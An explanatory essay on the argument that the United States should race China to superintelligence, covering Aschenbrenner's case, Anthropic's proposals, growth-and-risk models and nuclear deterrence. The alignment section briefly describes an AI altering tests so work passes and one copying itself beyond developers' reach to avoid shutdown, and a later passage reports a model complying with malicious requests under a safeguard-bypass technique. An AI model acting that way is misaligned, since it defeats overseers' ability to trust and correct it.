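# Racing to superintelligence to keep a lead over rivals, and whether a lead makes catastrophe less likely

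## What it means to race and to lead

Some American writers and officials hold that the United States should build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, well before China does. Their reasons are partly military and economic. They also argue that a comfortable lead would make development safer, because the leading country could slow down when the technology becomes dangerous without being overtaken. Critics answer that the effort to get the lead creates much of the danger that the lead is supposed to reduce. Both camps use "race" and "lead" loosely, so defining these words makes it easier to see where they disagree.

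### Basic terms

Writers on the subject usually distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a less demanding milestone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Such a system could draft a contract or repair a program about as well as a very good lawyer or engineer. A superintelligence might solve in an afternoon a drug-design problem that would take a research institute years. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and forecasts even of AGI vary widely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved earlier, and a few researchers believe AGI already exists.

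The word "superintelligence" has recently acquired a second meaning in American politics. According to Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to 'self-police'*, President Donald Trump said on 29 September 2026 that he would officially rename AI "super intelligence" because, in his view, it is not artificial. That usage covers all AI, including a government chatbot, but the dispute about a lead concerns the technical sense.

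An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train its successor. The successor, being more capable, would find the next improvement sooner, and the intervals would keep shrinking. Rendall and colleagues think the AI engineering that coding agents now do is arguably an early stage of this. Others doubt the process would be so fast, because better ideas still need chips to run on and factories to make the chips.

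Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It can fail in ordinary ways. If developers reward a system whenever its software passes a set of tests, the system may learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the software. The developers can still notice this and retrain it. Loss of control is a much worse outcome, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct them. For example, developers might try to shut down a system and find that it has already copied itself to computers they cannot reach.

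### Three measures of a lead

Racing means developing as fast as possible because a rival might get there first. Calling this a race assumes that arriving first matters, which is not true of most technologies. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which every developed country now has, regardless of who had it first. Nuclear weapons were different, because for a few years one country had them and the others had nothing comparable. Stealth bombers gave the United States a smaller advantage, since its rivals had planes that were only somewhat easier to detect. How much a lead in AI is worth depends on which of these cases AI resembles.

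People usually measure a lead in time, meaning how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. They can also compare how much the leader's and follower's best systems can do on a given date, or compare resources such as electricity, skilled staff and compute (the chips and processing power used to train and run AI models).

A small invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. An American laboratory has 100,000 chips and a Chinese laboratory has 10,000. In resources, the American lead is tenfold. The Chinese laboratory nevertheless matches every American model after six months, because it learns from published methods and because each additional chip adds less than the one before. Both laboratories test their models on the same 1,000 problems, and each laboratory's newest model solves 8 more problems every month. The gap in capability is whatever the leader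 gained during the lag:

capability gap = monthly progress × lag in months = 8 × 6 = 48 problems.

The American model might solve 480 problems and the Chinese one 432. Many users would hardly notice the difference, even though one laboratory has ten times as many chips as the other.

If AI systems then take over the research and progress rises to 80 problems a month, a follower that stays six months behind will be 480 problems behind once the faster pace has lasted six months. Its lag in time has not changed, but the leader's model may now solve 960 problems when the follower's solves 480.

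Alexander and Leopold Aschenbrenner attach very different importance to a lead of the same length, mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Alexander writes that outside the most extreme scenarios, a country two years behind has slightly worse AI. He grants that a country six months behind could lose everything overnight in a very fast intelligence explosion, but he doubts that current methods will produce one. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* is the best-known statement of the case for an American lead, finds such an explosion plausible. He argues that it could take only months to go from roughly human-level systems to substantially superhuman ones.

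Aschenbrenner measures the lead in more than one way. His "healthy lead" is a lead in time, such as two years. Elsewhere he expresses the West's advantage in algorithms as compute, saying that in a few years it might be equivalent to having a cluster (the linked chips on which a company trains a model) ten or even a hundred times larger. This conversion is useful, but we cannot tell from it how many months a rival would need to close the gap, and a rival who steals the algorithms closes it at once.

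Politicians rarely say how they measure a lead in AI. The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the United States is "leading by a lot", without saying in what. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capability are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead.

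### Going faster and slowing the rival

A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up its own work or by slowing its rival's. These affect safety differently, even when they lengthen the lead by the same amount.

Suppose American developers are on course to reach superintelligence in 2032 and Chinese developers in 2033. The United States could extend its lead to two years either through a crash programme that brings the American date forward to 2031 or through export controls (US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China) that push the Chinese date back to 2034. The crash programme would leave one year less to solve alignment before the first superintelligence exists. The export controls would not shorten that time, and they would make it easier for the Americans to use some of their lead for caution. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control can therefore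 consistently support the controls and oppose the crash programme. The same person might also favour better security at American laboratories, since theft is one way rivals catch up.

A rival may regard controls meant to slow it as a hostile act and put more effort into its programme than it otherwise would have. The dates in the example would then change again.

Most American proposals combine the two methods, speeding up American development and slowing down rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The distinction between the methods hardly matters to someone who only wants to win, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants the lead for the sake of safety.

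### The catastrophes at issue

Two of the four outcomes that recur in the debate are loss of control and great-power war. Such a war could start with a preventive attack, a strike on a rival's programme to stop it from gaining an advantage later. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would hasten the automation of military decisions, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. They also note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, over which China and the United States might fight anyway.

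Aschenbrenner worries most that a Chinese victory would bring permanent tyranny. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them. A ruler with superintelligence could replace these people with obedient machines and detect disloyalty almost perfectly, so neither a coup nor a revolt could remove him. Alexander is less troubled. He argues that a ruler whom nobody could threaten would have little reason to put people in camps, though he concedes that this assumes the ruler is not a sadist.

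The remaining danger is that mass-casualty weapons could spread to many more hands. Aschenbrenner's example is North Korea, which according to the US government runs a national biological weapons programme. He suspects that the programme is limited by its small number of top scientists. Millions of AI scientists would remove that limit, and terrorist groups might eventually be able to afford such weapons.

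A lead can make one of these outcomes less likely and another more likely. If the United States were two years ahead and used part of that time for alignment work, the risk of loss of control would presumably fall, but China would have a stronger motive to attack American data centres before the gap became irreversible. Similarly, a single dominant state might keep new weapons from everyone else, but the world would then depend on that state's current and future governments not to become tyrannical. Anyone who claims that a lead makes catastrophe less likely therefore has to say which catastrophe they mean and how to weigh it against the others.

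Some critics of racing also think losing would be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues list being overtaken by a rival as one of the three dangers of a race, alongside war and loss of control. They argue that at most one country can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

### How the dispute developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out many of the ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He discussed whether the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all others. He also considered that a state which saw this coming might act to prevent it. For most of the following decade, the people discussing the subject were mainly philosophers and AI researchers. Aschenbrenner's essays of June 2024 turned it into an argument about American national security.

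Five months later the argument reached Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, submitted its annual report, the *2024 Report to Congress*, on 19 November 2024. All 12 members had approved it. The report's first key recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts, and the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill the rated orders before others.

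The commissioners' definition of AGI was unusually demanding. It included surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, so they were proposing a race to something close to superintelligence. Neither of the two measures they specified for the programme concerned alignment. In a separate recommendation aimed at slowing China, they asked for more staff to enforce export controls and a joint task force to study how to limit China's access to advanced technologies.

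The executive branch adopted the language of racing the following year. On 23 July 2025, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (The White House, 2025) under the title "Winning the Race" (Ford, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025). On its opening page, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The government's online summary groups the plan's measures under three pillars. Two aim to speed things up by removing regulation and building data centres and power supply. The third covers diplomacy and security, including closing loopholes in the controls on chips.

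This was a different race from the one the commission had in mind. The summary mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the prize is commercial as much as military. On its *AI Action Plan* page, the government says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. A race for market share has no end point, and a country that comes second does not lose everything. The plan is also not only about speed, since it provides for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work.

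The disagreement among industry leaders became public in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft among those who indicated that they agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown.

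Trump answered the next day, during a visit to Ireland. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that if the companies found their unreleased models frightening, they should slow down by themselves and stop pretending that they needed permission.

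Trump repeated his position on 29 September, promising never to stifle the technology and, according to The Korea Times, saying the contest with China would have a winner and a loser and no "second place". He signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls and outside audits. Days earlier the American and Chinese governments had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but he made clear he did not want much more cooperation: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

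Trump has also said that winning would help address the technology's risks, according to the Associated Press account of his remarks in Ireland that appears in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He did not explain how. Aschenbrenner's explanation is that the leader can give up part of its advantage to do extra work on alignment. This requires the leader to be willing to slow down at some point, and Trump has so far treated the American lead as a reason not to. Under both the voluntary accord and Sacks's advice, the companies decide whether to slow down.

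## The case for an American lead

Aschenbrenner argues for a wide American lead, not just a narrow victory, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The chapter mixes military, political and safety arguments, which support a lead in different ways and are easier to distinguish when presented separately.

### The argument in five premises

1. Superintelligence would be militarily decisive. Billions of automated scientists could get through decades of weapons research in a few years. A lead of one to three years might then count for as much as the American-led coalition's technology did against Iraq in 1991, and Aschenbrenner thinks it could even disarm a nuclear power.

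2. China can compete. Chinese factories seem able to make chips that he considers good enough, and in the past decade China has built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal the algorithms it lacks, because American laboratories guard them badly.

3. A dictatorship that won could make its rule permanent, since obedient machines would protect it from coups and revolts. Aschenbrenner does not rest this only on the superiority of Western values. He writes that he does not know what the right values are, and that societies therefore need to stay able to correct their mistakes.

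4. Early arms control would not hold. If a few months' lead is decisive, every party to a treaty has a strong motive for breakout, meaning leaving or cheating on an agreement in order to race ahead before others can respond. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s were stable, he argues, because both sides kept thousands of warheads and a secret crash programme would have changed little.

5. A tight race forces recklessness. Developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure that they can control their systems. A country only two months ahead would not dare to.

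Conclusion: the United States and its democratic allies must hold a healthy lead, for which Aschenbrenner's figure is "say 2 years".

His argument depends on premise 1. He says American leadership in stealth or hypersonic missiles is desirable but not strictly necessary, because strength elsewhere can make up for falling behind. If the same were true of AI, there would be less reason to fear a narrow race. The argument also depends on premise 4, because two governments that could trust a treaty could slow down together and get the same time for safety without either being ahead. Premise 5 determines how long the lead must be. In an intelligence explosion as fast as the one he finds plausible, a few months would be enough to win, so the military argument alone does not require a two-year lead.

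Premise 2 makes the matter urgent. If China could not compete, a lead would be just as valuable, but the United States would have it without trying.

Aschenbrenner needs only a weaker version of premise 3, that a Chinese victory would be worse than an American one. Permanence strengthens the case, but thirty years of foreign domination would be bad enough. He needs the weaker version because his reasoning about caution applies to any leader. A two-year Chinese lead would give Beijing the same room to slow down, so that reasoning alone doesn't show that the leader should be the United States.

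The argument also assumes that the leader will slow down when it matters, and that the effort to gain the lead does not create more danger than the lead removes. Aschenbrenner's figure of a two-year lead is also rough. He contrasts it with a two-month lead but does not explain how he arrived at it, and the only delay he gives a length for is six months.

### What Aschenbrenner asks for and concedes

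His most urgent request is for security. In June 2024 he wrote that the laboratories had to be locked down before they leaked key breakthroughs, which he expected within 12 to 24 months. That period has now passed. He also wants the largest computing clusters built in the United States, not in dictatorships that offer easy money.

His third request is for the state to take charge. He thinks it is insane to leave superintelligence to a start-up, and Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* quotes his resulting forecast that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. He envisions joint ventures among the main laboratories, cloud companies and government agencies. The accord that Trump signed in September 2026 instead left development to the companies.

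Only the clusters would do much to speed up American research. Tighter security is meant to slow China, but it might also slow the Americans a little, since researchers could no longer share ideas as freely.

Aschenbrenner concedes that a narrow win would probably be "pyrrhic", because the struggle would have taken the world to the brink of destroying itself. That is a reason to want a wide lead. But he also expects that at least initially "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", because for a short time rivals could still disable a leader's data centres before it pulled away for good. This is harder to reconcile with his case, since a country two years ahead is the one about to pull away. His answer is to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win, but that works only if China does not attack before the offer is made.

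### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei proposed a similar strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (dated in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*). According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an informal coalition of democracies would work closely with private AI companies to gain a clear advantage. It would control the supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from authoritarian states. It would also offer autocracies the benefits of AI in return for ending their competition. Amodei says the aim is for democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them or use it to abuse their own people.

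Amodei calls the coalition an "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Current Affairs objects that Amodei divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, and that he would give the American military a terrible power.

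Amodei has partly answered the second complaint. According to The Decoder, he argues in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The warning is sound, because AI that could make a dictator's rule permanent in Beijing could do the same for an elected leader who no longer wanted to face elections. But once a coalition had the dominance Amodei wants for it, no outside power could make its members follow that rule.

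### Anthropic's two scenarios

Amodei's company, Anthropic, published a more detailed case, *2028*, on 14 May 2026. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match the new American systems of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the gap by putting AI to use faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheaper systems abroad.

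To reach the first scenario, Anthropic mainly proposes restricting China's access to technology. It wants the American government to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies from using overseas data centres to access chips they cannot import, and tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants to stop distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. It alleges that Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Its remaining proposal is to promote exports of American AI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in all these proposals because it competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

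Anthropic hopes for a much longer lead than the present one. It says American systems are "at least several months ahead", and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate of four to eight months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Even eight months is below the low end of Anthropic's range and only a third of Aschenbrenner's two years.

Anthropic differs most clearly from Aschenbrenner on what winning means. It warns that the word "race" can suggest a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest on four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad and each country's political stability through the economic upheaval. This version of the argument needs only a weaker form of premise 1, because a lead can be valuable even if it doesn't allow anyone to disarm a nuclear power. But it also means the leader can never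 relax, whereas Aschenbrenner can imagine a day when the United States has clearly won and can be generous. If the contest never ends, a country that spends six months on caution also enters the next round with a lead six months shorter.

Anthropic also makes a version of premise 5. It argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, private companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Its evidence, though, is about how careful Chinese developers are now. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared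 with 8% for American reference models. These figures are a reason to prefer that American models stay ahead, but we cannot tell from them whether American companies would be more careful with an 18-month lead than with a six-month one.

Anthropic describes breathing room for setting rules and norms, but the May 2026 proposals do not include a slowdown. Amodei added this missing step in September, when he called for the industry to slow down. Gan reports that he argued slower progress could allow a year or two for alignment and testing.

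### Speed as a good in itself

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic value speed because there is a rival. If China fell five years behind, they would have much less reason to hurry. Others think faster progress is good with or without a rival. Faster, Please! ends with the claim that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, because nobody can foresee every problem, but rich, technologically advanced societies have the resources to deal with problems as they arise. It allows for targeted regulation, but not a general slowdown.

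Web Smith goes further in *Strategy* (2026), published in the business newsletter 2PM. He argues that once a danger exists, spending time exposed to it does the most harm, so risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." He advises directing development carefully rather than slowing it down.

On this view, it makes little sense to build up a lead and then use it to slow down. If waiting is itself dangerous, a six-month delay during an intelligence explosion adds six months of danger, however far behind the rival is. Smith and Faster, Please! both cite in support an economics paper that Aschenbrenner wrote with Philip Trammell. The paper does contain such an argument, but with conditions that matter a good deal for AI.

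### Risk per year and risk per step

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely over the whole of the future. By this they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. They work with a hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. If we add up the hazard over all the years, we get the cumulative risk H, and the probability that the catastrophe ever happens is

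P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 1% a year for 20 years gives H = 0.20 and a probability of about 18%.

Whether a lead makes catastrophe less likely then depends on where the risk comes from. State risk comes from technology that already exists. A catastrophic nuclear war could start in any year that nuclear arsenals exist, so this risk accumulates over time. Transition risk comes from introducing something new. Each time a company trains a model stronger than any before it, nobody knows beforehand how it will behave, whether the company waited a month or a year to train it.

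A stripped-down version of the model shows why the difference matters. Suppose the world has to get through N steps of dangerous technology at a speed of v steps a year. State risk is h per year. Transition risk is k × v^z per year, where z says how sharply the danger rises with speed. Getting through takes N/v years, so

H = N × (h/v + k × v^(z−1)).

The first term always shrinks when v rises. If z = 1, the second term is the same at every speed, because each step carries a fixed risk. If z is above 1, the second term grows with speed, perhaps because people who introduce several new things at once have no time to learn from any of them. The table gives the results for 20 steps. State risk, where there is any, is 1% a year. The fixed risk in the fourth column is 1% per step. In the last column, z = 2 and k = 0.25%, so doubling the speed doubles the risk of each step.

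| Steps a year | Years needed | State risk only | Fixed risk per step only | State risk, plus a risk per step that rises with speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18% | 18% | 22% |
| 2 | 10 | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 5 | 5% | 18% | 22% |

With state risk alone, going faster is always safer. With a fixed risk per step, speed makes no difference, and only stopping for good would help, by avoiding the later steps. In the last column, the safest speed is √(h/k), here two steps a year. Going faster reduces the risk up to that speed and increases it beyond that.

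The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. If any state risk exists, permanent stagnation is therefore not the safest course, but this does not make every acceleration safe. Faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, and the safest rate can then be finite, as the paper explains in a passage that 2PM itself quotes. Smith omits this condition in advising never to brake.

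Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a second reason for optimism. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Existential risk could then rise at first and fall later, as some kinds of pollution have done, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth would make the fall come sooner. In their model, this makes long-run survival possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people grow richer. Otherwise, the hazard declines too slowly and a catastrophe eventually happens.

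The effect is modest in their simulation. With a hazard of 0.1% a year today and growth of 2% a year, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year advance in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. A one-year advance would add less than 0.1 points. The benefit would be larger if today's hazard were higher. But the argument is about the growth of whole economies over centuries, so it gives little support for trying to gain a few months in AI.

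### When the argument fails for AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that all technology speeds up together, including the technology that protects us. They also describe a simple case in which safety tools improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates. The acceleration turns a finite cumulative risk, which civilisation may survive indefinitely, into an infinite one, which makes catastrophe certain eventually. A crash programme for superintelligence could easily resemble this case, because it would speed up AI capability, while alignment research would keep up only if somebody made sure it did.

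Gan applies the same distinction to AI development. His model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Following the AI Futures Project, he assumes this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that humanity irreversibly loses control. He considers a rule that reserves minimum shares of a company's compute for customers and for safety research, which slows capability research enough to stretch the period to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. In ten versions of the model with different assumptions about how safety research works, the rule lowers the probability by 15 to 71 points.

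Gan stresses that his magnitudes are judgments, not estimates, but even the smallest of these benefits is almost three times the loss. To use the growth argument against slowing down for safety, someone would have to be fairly sure that the safety research would be useless, in which case a lead would be of little use for safety either.

The model of growth and risk also doesn't distinguish between countries. Faster Chinese research would lower the total risk as much as faster American research, so the model can't be used to decide who should be ahead. It assumes that a planner weighs consumption against survival and chooses sensibly, whereas governments in a race may not. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the decline in risk. Risk might also never decline if advanced AI systems acquired fixed values before people understood the danger, since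 the systems might then underestimate it.

The fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are, according to an objection to an early draft of the paper in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. This is close to Aschenbrenner's own fifth premise. If it is right, growth does not make rivals more careful while they still fear each other, and the argument that wealth brings safety is least reliable in the tight race that Aschenbrenner wants to avoid. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that sufficiently bad policy can overturn their result. They also write that their paper does not support the view that society should never sacrifice much for safety, which they suggest one might read into the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto against heavy AI regulation.

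## Whether the first to superintelligence would dominate

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its superiority is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the same definition in *Against racing to AGI*. A state might gain such an advantage by force, or by becoming so rich that nobody could resist it. A decisive military advantage is narrower. A state has one if it can defeat a rival's armed forces, including any nuclear weapons, without suffering damage it would find unacceptable.

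In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale treats the ability to disarm every other nuclear power as a decisive strategic advantage in itself. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is more cautious, arguing that even with "wonder-weapons", a powerful state would face limits on what it could achieve politically. For example, a country that had destroyed every Chinese missile would still have to get China's 1.4 billion people to do what it wanted.

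The case for racing depends only on the military kind of advantage, but that advantage has to hold against a great power with nuclear weapons. Americans would have enough reason to fear a Chinese victory if it let China disarm the United States and dictate terms, even if Beijing couldn't govern the whole planet. If winning brought only better drones or a larger economy, it would still be worth something, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that losing would be much less frightening, since the losers could catch up and, at least together, could resist the winner.

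### From automated research to a disarmed rival

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes how the leader could disarm its rivals. Automated scientists first speed up weapons research. He imagines the military advances of the twentieth century happening in less than ten years, with an army going from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years and to nuclear missiles a couple of years later. Robots then automate the factories, the economy grows by tens of percent a year, and the leader can build millions of interceptors and billions of drones. Finally, it defeats its rivals' nuclear deterrents, using better sensors to find their submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones to sabotage their weapons, and missile defence to stop whatever survives.

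Economists disagree about the industrial step. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but concludes that nobody should be highly confident of it, partly because of physical bottlenecks in production. RAND, an American research organisation, simulated one world with fully autonomous AI and another where AI only assists people. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher with autonomous AI, and RAND regards its results as an upper bound.

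Suppose a leader and a follower start with economies of equal size, and the follower's grows by 2% a year. If the leader's grows 3.8 percentage points faster, it will be about 1.4 times as large as the follower's after ten years. If the leader's grows by 30% a year, it will be 11 times as large. Only the second result resembles the overwhelming production that Aschenbrenner describes.

He claims that a few months' lead could be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion. This claim depends less on industry, because the first superintelligences might shut down older militaries by hacking them, or threaten every opposing leader with a fairly small swarm of drones.

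### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched them in numbers, although attackers in that position normally want three to five times as many soldiers as the defender. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

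Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition in the Gulf War had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, and he compares this to a lead of one to three years in superintelligence. The two figures are consistent if military technology advances about ten times as fast as it used to, because a two-year lead would then equal 20 years of ordinary progress.

The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can defeat a large conventional army. But the coalition had already built its guided bombs and stealth aircraft, whereas whoever leads in AI will at first have only better designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

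In a chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons can protect a weak state from a much stronger one. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition's better tank sights would have mattered much less if Iraq had been able to destroy several American cities.

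So we can learn little from the Gulf War about whether a leader in AI could disarm a nuclear rival, and the case for racing depends most on the assumption that it could.

### Converting months into capability

To judge how much a lead is worth, it helps to know how far apart the two countries' AI systems would be. One measure of AI capability is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. If this length keeps doubling at a steady rate, the leader's models can handle tasks longer than the follower's by a factor of

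2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The table compares this with a slower rate of one doubling every four months.

| Lead | Factor if length doubles every 4 months | Factor if length doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 4.1 |
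| 12 months | 8 | 17 |
| 24 months | 64 | 295 |

At the slower rate, if the follower's best model can do 10-hour tasks, a leader two months ahead has a model that can do 14-hour tasks, and a leader two years ahead has one that can do 640-hour tasks, which is about four months of full-time work.

This doesn't give the leader 64 times as much military power. The leader wouldn't have 64 times as many missiles, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for a first strike. Military power also depends on what the other side can prevent. If the follower's model can already design convincing decoys, the leader may gain little from a model that can work alone for months.

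Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that there may be no single level of capability at which AI defeats everything below it. If the levels were numbered, a country at level 30 might dominate a country at level 15 but not one only slightly behind.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Fearon thinks that to disarm a well-prepared rival, the leader would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. He doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

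The rival can also make the task harder, often without advanced AI. It can deploy decoys, choose its movements at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon mentions a suggestion that submarines could move to large lakes, such as Lake Baikal, if the oceans became transparent. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-smuggling routes. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

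Missile defence would have to be far better than it is now. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which defenders intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. With nuclear warheads, the remaining three would have caused nuclear explosions. For a 90% chance of stopping all 300, each interception would need about a 99.965% chance of success, assuming failures are independent.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost has been the main obstacle to missile defense. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker and loses the contest. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country. In his example, interceptors fall to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, so the rival can no longer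 protect its deterrent by building more missiles. The leader could also afford a large constellation of radar satellites to detect submarines by their wakes, and underwater drones to follow them.

Pimpale's figures only partly support this. A $10 million interceptor would have to become ten times cheaper to match the price of the missile, and a hundred times cheaper to reach $100,000. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and overheads account for roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of this work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. He expects components to become cheaper too, and thinks the savings would be greater in defence, where paperwork and security clearances add to the bill. He may be right, but these additional savings would have to cut costs by more than another factor of three for the interceptor to match the missile's price.

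Speed is a more serious problem for Fearon. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that countermeasures worked during the Cold War because technology advanced slowly enough for rivals to adapt. If the United States had possessed working intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces.

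*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example of how far military forces could fall behind. In its scenario, AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast by 2030. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines is first deployed, the field would already be fifty years beyond where it would otherwise have been expected to be at the end of that submarine's service life.

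Fearon accepts that the speed of countermeasures depends on politics and organisation, and that trying to restore a deterrent could be dangerous. His argument is convincing if the leader needs years to build satellites and interceptors, because its rival can use those years to develop countermeasures. It is weaker if the leader can deploy new weapons faster than the rival can change its forces.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that when we speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent, we may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this kind of objection and replies that if we assume AI can do anything physics permits, racing still makes little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

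### Why winning might not bring control

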